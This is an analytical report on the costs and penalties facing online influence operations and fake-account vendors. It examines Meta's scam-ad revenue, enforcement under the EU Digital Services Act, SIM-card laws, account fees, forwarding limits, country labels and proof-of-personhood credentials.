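Meta's staff estimated that verifying every advertiser worldwide would cost about $2 billion and could reduce revenue by up to 4.8 per cent, or $7.9 billion of 2024 revenue. The expected fines of $1 billion were about a tenth of that total. Rules in Europe and Britain that made Meta liable for its users' scam losses could have cost it up to $9.3 billion, nearly as much as verification. That liability might have changed the decision, but Meta's staff considered a worldwide requirement unlikely, and the company chose to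 wait for laws that forced it to act. Meta has since set a 90 per cent target for verified advertising, according to PPC Land, though about 30 per cent of its advertising revenue still came from unverified advertisers.

### The penalty rules in force

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Commission can fine a very large platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, which for Meta would be $9.9 billion on its 2024 revenue. The law requires these platforms to reduce threats to elections and civic debate, among other risks, so the Commission could use it against a platform that neglects influence operations. A platform can avoid a fine by promising binding changes (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). One that ignores a decision faces daily penalties. Peers gives their limit as 5 per cent of annual turnover per day, but the Commission interprets it as 5 per cent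 of average daily turnover, or about $22.5 million a day for Meta.

The Commission imposed its first fine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), €120 million on X, in December 2025. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists the breaches: X's paid blue checkmarks misled users, its advertising archive was inadequate, and it obstructed researchers who wanted public data. None of these breaches was an influence operation, but researchers need advertising archives and public data to find one. Bouchaud and colleagues, for example, traced Doppelgänger through Meta's archive.

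X had 60 working days to propose changes to the checkmark and 90 to fix the other problems (European Audiovisual Observatory, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). The EU accepted X's proposed remedies in July 2026 (Boursorama, *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025*, 2026). X is still asking an EU court to annul the decision, and the US Justice Department has backed X (ABC News, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

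Larger fines followed for online shops that failed to keep out illegal products. *AliExpress fine* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission announced a €550 million fine for AliExpress in July 2026, then a record. Temu was fined €200 million, and the EU later accepted its plan to improve, as *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (Euronews, 2026) reports. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, a review by Sarah K (2026) for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, highlights child safety and addictive design.

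Meta may be fined next. On 3 December 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect users from scam ads, and suggested advertiser verification as one remedy (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026)). Meta can still reply before any final decision. The Commission opened the case in April 2024, 31 months earlier. If the legally risky scam ads kept bringing in $3.5 billion every six months, they earned Meta about $18 billion in that time, almost twice the maximum fine. But the $18 billion is worldwide revenue, so a maximum fine could still exceed Meta's gain from scam ads shown in Europe.

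Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to guard against foreign interference, among other offences, and allows fines of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. For Meta, the limit would be about $16.5 billion, based on its 2024 revenue.

In the United States, an FTC rule in force since October 2024 bans fake reviews and the sale or purchase of fake followers and views, with penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. The ban on fake followers covers people who exaggerate their influence "for a commercial purpose", so it may not cover a politician who buys followers to win votes. It probably still covers the seller, because a shop could use the same followers. If each of Devumi's follower orders had counted as one violation, the maximum penalty would have been $2.9 billion, but Calas could still have paid only $250,000.

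Lawsuits are another means of enforcement. BLB&G's *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026) accuses Meta of helping scammers by promoting supposedly vetted business partners, some of whom place the scammers' ads.

The next table compares the penalties with what the operations earned or cost. Settlement figures are the amounts the parties agreed to pay, which may differ from what the authorities received.

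| Case | Penalty announced | Agreed or collected | Known income or cost | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devumi and its owner | $2.55 million | $300,000 | About $15 million in revenue | Nearly 2 years after exposure |
| Six firms behind the fake comments | $5.0 million | $5.0 million | The client spent $4.2 million | 4 to 6 years |
| Kramer, Biden call | $6 million | No known payment | No reliable total | 8 months |
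| Lingo Telecom, Biden call | $2 million | $1 million | No figure | 7 months |
| Meta, scam ads in Taiwan | $180,000 per ad | About $590,000 in fines in 2025 | $342 million a year from ads that broke its rules | About a year |
| X, European Union | €120 million | X is contesting it | No figure | 2 years |
| Meta, scam ads in the European Union | No fine yet | Nothing | $7 billion a year worldwide | 31 months so far |
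| Meta, Doppelgänger ads | No known fine | Nothing | At least $338,000 | No known case |

### Putting a price on persuasion

None of these authorities had to calculate the harm done by changing people's minds. A court calculating that harm would have to multiply the number of people who saw the material by the share it persuaded and by the value of each changed opinion.

Platforms can supply the first number, such as the roughly 123,000 clicks on Doppelgänger's ads. The share persuaded is much harder to establish. In their comparison of chatbots and advertising, Chen, Kalla and colleagues assumed a lasting effect of 0.05 percentage points for an advertisement and 5 points for a conversation with a chatbot. If each click came from a different person, that would mean about 60 changed opinions at the advertising rate or about 6,150 at the chatbot rate.

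A court could ask for an experiment that shows the material to one random group and not to another. Suppose half the population holds the opinion in question. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / d²

people, where d is the effect written as a fraction. An effect of 5 points needs about 1,570 people per group, which is a normal survey. An effect of 0.05 points needs about 15.7 million. If propaganda works about as well as ordinary advertising, nobody could prove its effect in court this way, even if it changed thousands of minds across a large country.

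Changed opinions also have no market price. One substitute is the cost of persuading the same number of people back. Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot could persuade people for $74 each, which would put Doppelgänger's harm between $4,600 and $455,000. That range covers only one source of uncertainty, and the method ignores how close the election was, even though sixty votes occasionally decide who governs.

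Courts can measure some narrower harms. A company can show that it lost sales after a false story, and a person can claim damages for defamation. Bank statements record scam victims' losses, which is why Meta's staff could estimate the company's liability for them. People who believed a false story about Ukraine usually have no comparable loss.

An operator's gain is easier to prove. The FTC could name the sum Calas had allegedly received, although it couldn't collect most of it. A platform's gain is less clear because it depends on who would have bought the advertising space instead. Turnover is the easiest to prove, since listed companies publish it, but it reflects the company's size rather than the seriousness of the offence, so the 6 per cent limit is the same whether a platform ran eight propaganda ads or 8,000. Below that limit, the Commission has to consider the gravity of the breach,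 so it still partly faces the problem of measuring harm.

Taiwan's approach avoids most of this because the authority sets a fine for an act it can count. A fixed penalty for each fake account sold would have the same advantage, and legislators could add one for each payout to an unidentified page owner.

### What free-speech law permits

American courts would probably strike down a law that fined people for lying about politics or for hiding who they were, even if it were aimed at influence operations. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about receiving a military medal. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), it overturned a $100 fine on a woman who had handed out anonymous leaflets against a school tax.

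Fraud and the misuse of other people's identities get much less protection. Every American penalty in the table depended on such conduct: a falsified phone number, stolen names, or fake followers that customers used to deceive others. AI doesn't weaken those cases, but it may help operators avoid them. An American prosecutor has little basis for a case against a content mill that invents a person, writes its own text and never asks readers for money.

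The European Convention on Human Rights allows more restrictions on speech, if the law sets them out and they are necessary in a democratic society. Courts also consider whether a penalty is proportionate, which would be hard to show for a fine based on a guess about how persuasive the speech was. The DSA mostly avoids this question by fining platforms for poor procedures instead of fining people for what they post. American officials have still described the law as online censorship.

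### Why operators abroad escape

Every company in the table that agreed to pay did business in the country that penalised it, but most operators of influence campaigns aimed at foreigners have no business in the country that would penalise them. Their own governments may not act either. Propellerfish, a consultancy Meta hired in 2024, concluded that dishonest advertisers in China faced "little or no risk" because the government does not interfere when they target people overseas. The Social Design Agency faces even less risk, because its client is the Russian government.

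Identifying a foreign offender can be as hard as collecting from one. Beijing Tengze was among Meta's 200 biggest advertisers, and more than half of its ads broke Meta's rules on deception. Reuters looked for its headquarters and found that the registered address did not exist. New accounts are also cheap. A Reuters reporter told three advertising agencies that he wanted to run banned ads, and each set up an account for him for $30 or less, payable in cryptocurrency. Advertiser verification would make this harder, but Propellerfish found that advertisers were already using AI to forge verification documents.

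Authorities can sometimes seize money even when they can't arrest anyone. The FBI seized $214 million from the promoters of a stock fraud that found its victims through Facebook and Instagram ads, according to Reuters reporting collected by the Pulitzer Prizes. Prosecutors charged seven people, who were still believed to be at large abroad. Influence operations rarely leave that much money where authorities can seize it. When the US Justice Department moved against Doppelgänger, it targeted 32 web domains, which cost very little to replace. Payouts that a platform still owes a page would be a better target, because the platform holds the money and the page's owner has already done the work. But a court could seize them only if the platform held them long enough for an investigator to find the page.

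## Trials and natural experiments on making accounts and posting costlier

A platform can raise an operator's costs without finding or suing anyone, because everybody who opens an account goes through the same checks. Friction on entry makes an account harder to open, through a phone code, an identity check or a fee. Friction on volume limits how much each account can post or forward. Friction on credibility shows readers information that weakens an account's disguise, such as the country it is run from. Most platforms already ask new users for a phone code, as *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025) reports, and vendors sell those codes for a few cents. So it matters whether any measure has raised that price and kept it up.

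### Google's action against free phone numbers

The best before-and-after evidence is more than ten years old. In *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (2014), Iatskiv, Grier and McCoy tracked the trade in phone-verified Google accounts. Over ten months, they bought 4,695 of these accounts and studied a sample of 300,000 more. The project's slides, *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse* (Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues), put the price of a phone-verified account at 10 to 100 times that of an unverified one. Sellers charged $85 to $500 per thousand phone-verified accounts, while a thousand Yahoo accounts cost $8.

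Sellers then discovered free internet phone services. By reusing phone numbers from these services, they could get 25 accounts for solving one CAPTCHA, and the market price of Google accounts fell by 30 to 40 per cent. In January 2014 Google blocked the most abused free numbers. It also set a limit of one account per number for other internet phone numbers and for those of some Indian and Indonesian mobile networks. The price returned to its earlier level.

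Google had closed a loophole, which only returned the price of accounts to its earlier level from 30 or 40 per cent below. That is a rise of 43 to 67 per cent, but only four to six cents on an account costing 8.5 cents. When the team bought another 2,478 accounts in April, the share from the carrier behind most of the earlier ones had fallen from 80 to 12 per cent. Sellers had moved partly to internet phone services the team had not seen before. The team then stopped buying accounts, so nobody knows whether the higher price lasted beyond about three months.

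Google's other defences probably cost buyers more. Google disabled 68 per cent of the first batch of accounts within a month, so at ten cents per account, a buyer paid about 31 cents for each one still active.

The new limits also affected many honest people. On the Indian and Indonesian networks that sellers abused most, 91 to 99 per cent of users were legitimate, according to Thomas and colleagues. A limit of one account per number makes it hard for family members who share a phone to have separate accounts.

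### Russia's ban on passing on SIM cards

Russia went much further in 2025. From April nobody could hold more than 20 SIM cards. Business Magazine's *From September 1, Russians will be able to establish a self-ban* (2025) reports that almost 25,000 people were over the limit and held 6 million numbers, about 240 each. On 1 September it also became illegal to give a SIM card to anyone except a close relative. Individuals face fines of 30,000 to 50,000 roubles ($370 to $620) and organisers face up to three years in prison, according to Meduza's *No more phone sharing, VPN ads, or ‘foreign agent’ teachers* (2025).

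According to the University of Cambridge, vendors stopped selling verifications on Russian numbers that month. No other SIM law has had such a visible effect on the market. But vendors based in Russia kept selling other countries' numbers. A British code cost 10 cents, compared with 8 cents for a Russian one, so an operator who wanted 1,000 Facebook accounts would have paid about $20 more. The ban is a real obstacle only for someone who needs a Russian number, for instance to pose as a Russian on a messaging app.

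Illegal cards may now be expensive. The first criminal case under the law involved contracts passed to third parties for 9,000 roubles ($111) each, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Opens First Criminal Case Under New SIM Card Transfer Law* (2025). A vendor charging eight cents a code would have to sell almost 1,400 codes to recover that. But police didn't say what the cards were for, and a bank fraudster can afford to pay far more for a number than a seller of fake likes can.

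It is harder to tell whether abuse fell. According to www1.ru (2026), Russian official Artem Sheikin said phone crime had declined, but he credited a separate measure that began on the same day and lets people block remote SIM registration in their own names. In October the authorities also reportedly told mobile operators to block the codes that new Telegram and WhatsApp users need, though Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian telecom operators block new users from registering with Telegram and WhatsApp* (2025) could only partly confirm this. If fewer fake Russian accounts appeared on those apps that autumn, any of these measures could be the reason.

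The burden on everyone else is easier to see. A foreigner who wants a Russian SIM card needs, among other things, a notarised passport translation, a national insurance number, migration papers, a government website account and verified biometrics, according to HSE University's *SIM cards*. Meduza considers fraud mostly a pretext for the laws that took effect that September, which also punished people for searching for "extremist" material. A government that can link every phone number to an identified person can use those records to find critics as easily as fraudsters.

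### Britain's ban and Europol's raid

Britain's ban on SIM farms came into force only recently. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, and the fraud minister, Lord Hanson, described the ban as "now in force" in an announcement that Jackson (2026) covered on 3 November in *Vodafone UK and NCA help police smash criminal SIM farm networks*. The University of Cambridge dated the law to April 2025, but the government had only announced its plans then. The ban covers devices that can use five or more SIM cards to send texts or make calls in bulk. Anyone who possesses or supplies one without a legitimate reason faces an unlimited fine in England and Wales, or up to £5,000 in Scotland and Northern Ireland.

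The same announcement reported eight arrests and the recovery of more than a million stolen card details. *VodafoneThree helps police crack down on SIM farms* (Baldock, 2026) quotes a National Crime Agency official as saying that SIM farms let criminals create "huge numbers of fake online accounts". But the suspects were allegedly phishing for bank cards, and the investigation must have started before the ban, so the arrests provide no evidence about the ban's effect on influence operations.

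Nobody has yet published phone number prices from before and after Britain's ban on SIM farms. Researchers could use the Cambridge index, COTSI, to compare the prices of British numbers with those in similar countries that passed no such law. A price rise in Britain alone would be good evidence that the ban had hurt suppliers. It would not show that fewer fake accounts were taking part in British debates, since operators could switch to foreign numbers. The law's definition of a SIM farm may also miss virtual numbers, which need no bank of cards. In a January 2026 debate, Hanson called physical SIM farms the most immediate and proven risk, according to Comms Council UK (2026).

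In October 2025, Europol and police forces in several countries also acted directly against vendors, shutting down a SIM farm network based largely in Latvia. Security Affairs' *SIMCARTEL operation* reports that they seized 1,200 SIM boxes, 40,000 active SIM cards and two websites that rented out phone numbers from more than 80 countries. Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025) reports seven arrests. Customers had used the service to create more than 49 million fake accounts, according to ThaiCERT's *Europol Dismantles SIM Farm Network Supporting Over 49 Million Fake Accounts Worldwide*.

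Investigators froze €431,000 in bank accounts and €266,000 in cryptocurrency, according to The Hacker News' *Europol Dismantles SIM Farm Network* (2025). The total is about 1.4 cents for each fake account. The owners also lost their equipment and four luxury cars, and they had presumably spent or hidden some of their earnings, but the frozen sum is consistent with a business that sells a very large number of accounts at a tiny margin.

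No prices have been published for the weeks on either side of the raid. Reuters' *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* names the four vendors that supplied the Cambridge team's data, and the seized websites were not among them. Two months after the raid, the index still listed a US number for X at 8 cents, so any effect on that price was small or short-lived. SMS-Activate, which closed later that December, had over 200,000 monthly users, according to *The SMS-Activate Shutdown*, a blog post by verifysms, which is in the same trade. Its closure might have been a useful natural experiment if it had not also removed one of the index's sources.

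Limiting how many SIM cards a person may hold also restricts this supply. In August 2026 India began enforcing a limit of nine mobile connections per person, or six in some regions, and gave operators until 30 November to introduce real-time checks, according to *New SIM rules come into effect that blocks excess mobile connections* (Kapoor, 2026). At nine cards each, the Latvian network would have needed more than 4,400 registered owners for its 40,000 cards. Finding that many people would take work, though recruiters could pay them. A security expert quoted in UNITED24 Media's *Russia Deactivates 18 Million SIM Cards as Mobile Control Measures Tighten* expects Russians to get around Russia's checks by using nominal owners.

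### What a $1 or $5 account would cost

In October 2023, X announced a trial called Not A Bot in New Zealand and the Philippines, where new users had to verify a phone number and pay about $1 a year before they could post, like or reply. People who didn't pay could still read posts. X has published no figures for spam or lost sign-ups, so the trial is evidence only that a platform can charge such a fee. Even good figures would have been hard to interpret, since an operator could register in a country outside the trial. The fee also exempted existing accounts, which gave an advantage to anyone with a stock of old ones.

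A simple calculation can at least show who would be burdened by a fee that applied everywhere. The next table compares a campaign of 10 million comments, an AI-run Facebook page and an ordinary user. It assumes that the campaign posts 20 comments from each account, and that the page's owner keeps five accounts and has to replace all of them every month.

| | Accounts per year | At $1 each | At $5 each | For comparison |
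|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment campaign | 500,000 | $500,000 | $2.5 million | $158,000 for AI text and ten-cent accounts |
| AI-run page | 60 | $60 | $300 | $11,856 yearly profit |
| Ordinary user | 1 | $1 | $5 | $350 average monthly income in Sri Lanka |

A fee of $1 per account would raise the comment campaign's total cost to $608,000, almost four times what it is now. The same fee would take 0.5 per cent of the page owner's profit for the year, and a $5 fee would take 2.5 per cent. Entry fees therefore work against operations that need many disposable accounts, but hardly at all against content mills, which need only a few pages.

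A state could still pay, since $2.5 million is only about a third of the Company's ten-month budget, but it would more likely try to make each account last longer. If an account survived for 200 comments instead of 20, the campaign would need only 50,000 accounts, which at $1 each would cost no more than 500,000 do today. A fee therefore works only as long as the platform keeps finding and removing the accounts.

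If ten million honest users joined in a year, a $1 fee would cost them $10 million in total and add $450,000 to the campaign's costs. Many of them would have no bank card to pay with, and in Sri Lanka $5 is nearly half a day's income. A deposit that the platform returned after a year of good behaviour would be fairer, because honest users would get it back and operators would lose it each time the platform removed an account. But it wouldn't help people without a card, and the platform would have to handle appeals from people whose deposits it kept by mistake.

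### Limits on posting and forwarding

Limiting how much each account can post raises the account cost of each post. Suppose a platform's limits cut the number of posts an operator gets from an account before it is removed from 20 to five. If accounts cost eight cents each, the account cost per post rises from 0.4 to 1.6 cents. If they cost $1, it rises from 5 to 20 cents. Rate limits therefore add much more to an operator's costs on a platform where accounts are already expensive.

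The best-known limits on forwarding are WhatsApp's. In 2018 it began restricting how many chats a user could forward a message to at once, and in January 2019 it set the limit at five worldwide. In April 2020 it reduced the limit to one chat at a time for messages that had already passed through a chain of at least five people. WhatsApp reported that the number of these "highly forwarded" messages then fell by 70 per cent. It applied the rule everywhere at once, so there was no control group, and the early weeks of the pandemic were not a normal period for comparison. WhatsApp also can't read the messages, so it doesn't know whether falsehoods declined more than other forwarded messages did. Users can also avoid the limit by copying the text into a new message, which restarts the count.

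*Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (de Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues, 2019) used data from public groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia to simulate how messages spread under forwarding limits. The limits delayed the spread considerably but did not stop highly viral content. A delay may be useful in the last days before an election and gives fact-checkers more time. Forwarding limits do less against a paid network, which can start the same message in hundreds of groups at once and doesn't depend on strangers to forward it.

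Trials with control groups have mostly tested friction on ordinary users. TikTok and the behavioural design firm Irrational Labs tested a warning on videos whose claims fact-checkers could not confirm, with a second prompt before viewers could share them. Viewers who saw the prompts shared such videos 24 per cent less often and liked them 7 per cent less. This is good evidence that making people pause reduces sharing. The prompts would not slow software that runs fake accounts, so they would reduce how much real users share an operation's videos but not how much the operation itself posts.

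A larger experiment removed reshared posts from the feeds of consenting Facebook users for three months around the 2020 US election. Guess and colleagues reported in *Reshares on social media amplify political news but do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions* (2023) that these users saw much less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, and clicked on partisan news less often. Their political opinions did not measurably change, and they knew less about the news. The lost clicks are what matters to a content mill, but the same change would also take clicks from real newspapers.

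Limits on texting don't affect account farms much. In July 2026 the British regulator Ofcom told mobile networks to cap the number of messages sent from pay-as-you-go SIM cards, as Mobile News' *Ofcom orders tougher anti-scam measures for UK mobile operators* reports. Ofcom's *New rules to thwart text message scammers* presents the rules as a complement to the SIM-farm ban. The rules should hinder anyone who sends propaganda or scams by text, but a card that an account farm uses only to receive verification codes sends almost no messages, so it would never reach the cap.

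### Country labels on X

In November 2025, X began showing the country or region where each account is based. Within hours, users found that many popular accounts with American flags and pro-Trump names were run from places such as Nigeria, Bangladesh and Eastern Europe. Journalists had already traced some of this activity to X's own payouts, but now any reader could check an account's location without special tools.

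Some of the labels were wrong. X soon withdrew the field showing where an account was created because it was unreliable for some older accounts, and travellers or people who use privacy software can appear to be in the wrong country. Operators can also disguise their location. The University of Cambridge team supports country labels but warns that many of the vendors it studied sell ways around them. No public data show how many of the exposed accounts switched to a false location, lost followers or earned less afterwards.

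A country label hurts a foreign content mill more than a hired firm with local staff. The mill's owner must either pay every month to disguise each account's location or lose the readers who care where the posts come from. The accounts of the 200 Moldovans paid to post by the InfoLider network, by contrast, would have been correctly labelled as Moldovan. Some readers also won't care about the label, since someone who enjoys an angry post about migrants may not mind that a Sri Lankan wrote it.

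Country labels also reduce users' privacy. An exile who writes about politics at home may not want to reveal their new country to the authorities there. X lets users show a region instead of a country, which protects exiles a little but also makes the labels on influence operators' accounts less precise.

### Real accounts for rent

If new accounts become expensive, operators will look for old ones. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes shops that sell ready-made accounts, including three-month-old Gmail accounts for 6.6 yuan, or about 91 cents. Any check that applies only to new users raises the value of existing accounts, and with it the reward for stealing them. Few thieves would bother with an account worth eight cents, but one that saves a buyer $5 and comes with real friends is more worth stealing, and its owner bears the loss.

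Other people rent out their own numbers. According to ThaiCERT, the network that Europol shut down invited SIM card owners to earn passive income by receiving codes for strangers. These numbers belong to real subscribers on ordinary networks, so a platform can't reject them as virtual or identify them by carrier. Thomas and colleagues found that sellers typically had access to a phone number for less than an hour, compared with a month for ordinary users. A platform might therefore catch many rented numbers by sending another code a week later, but it would also lock out people who had lost their phones.

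Some customers have honest reasons to avoid giving their phone number. A woman hiding from a violent partner or an employee reporting misconduct needs an account that nobody can trace to her phone. One vendor, which has a commercial interest in making the claim, told Reuters that its users included software testers and "ordinary individuals concerned about protecting their personal data".

### Proof of personhood

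Proof of personhood aims to give each person one credential without revealing who they are. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which an issuer, such as a government or a foundation, checks that someone is a real person who has not enrolled before. That person can then prove to a website that they hold a credential, while cryptography prevents the website and the issuer from tracing what they do with it. If a website allowed one account per credential, an operator with 1,000 accounts would need 1,000 people and could no longer use software to create many accounts from one phone or identity card.

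The best-known version is World, formerly Worldcoin, which scans people's irises and has paid many of them in cryptocurrency. Regulators in Kenya, Spain and Hong Kong have ordered it to stop collecting scans, mainly over privacy and consent. In *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, accepts that the problem is real but warns that the system could leak private information, exclude people who can't reach a scanner, concentrate power in whoever makes the scanners, or accept fake people if someone breaks its security.

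He also points out that people can sell or rent their credentials, which seems the most serious objection for influence operations. The credential shows only that a person enrolled, and a language model can run the account and write its posts once the owner has handed it over. At a hypothetical rent of $5 a month, 1,000 accounts would cost $60,000 a year, compared with about €230 for maintaining 1,000 blank accounts on X. That would ruin a seller of cheap likes, but the InfoLider network already paid up to $170 a month for each real Moldovan, so its costs would not change.

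A platform can lower a credential's rental value by limiting how often the owner may move it and by letting the owner reclaim it at any time, so a buyer can't be sure of keeping it. However, the people most willing to rent are those who need $5 most. If the platform bans the account, they lose their only credential, while the operator just has to find another person. Adler and colleagues propose several competing issuers so that nobody depends on a single one, which would exclude fewer people. But each additional issuer also gives everyone another credential to rent out, which leaves more accounts for sale.
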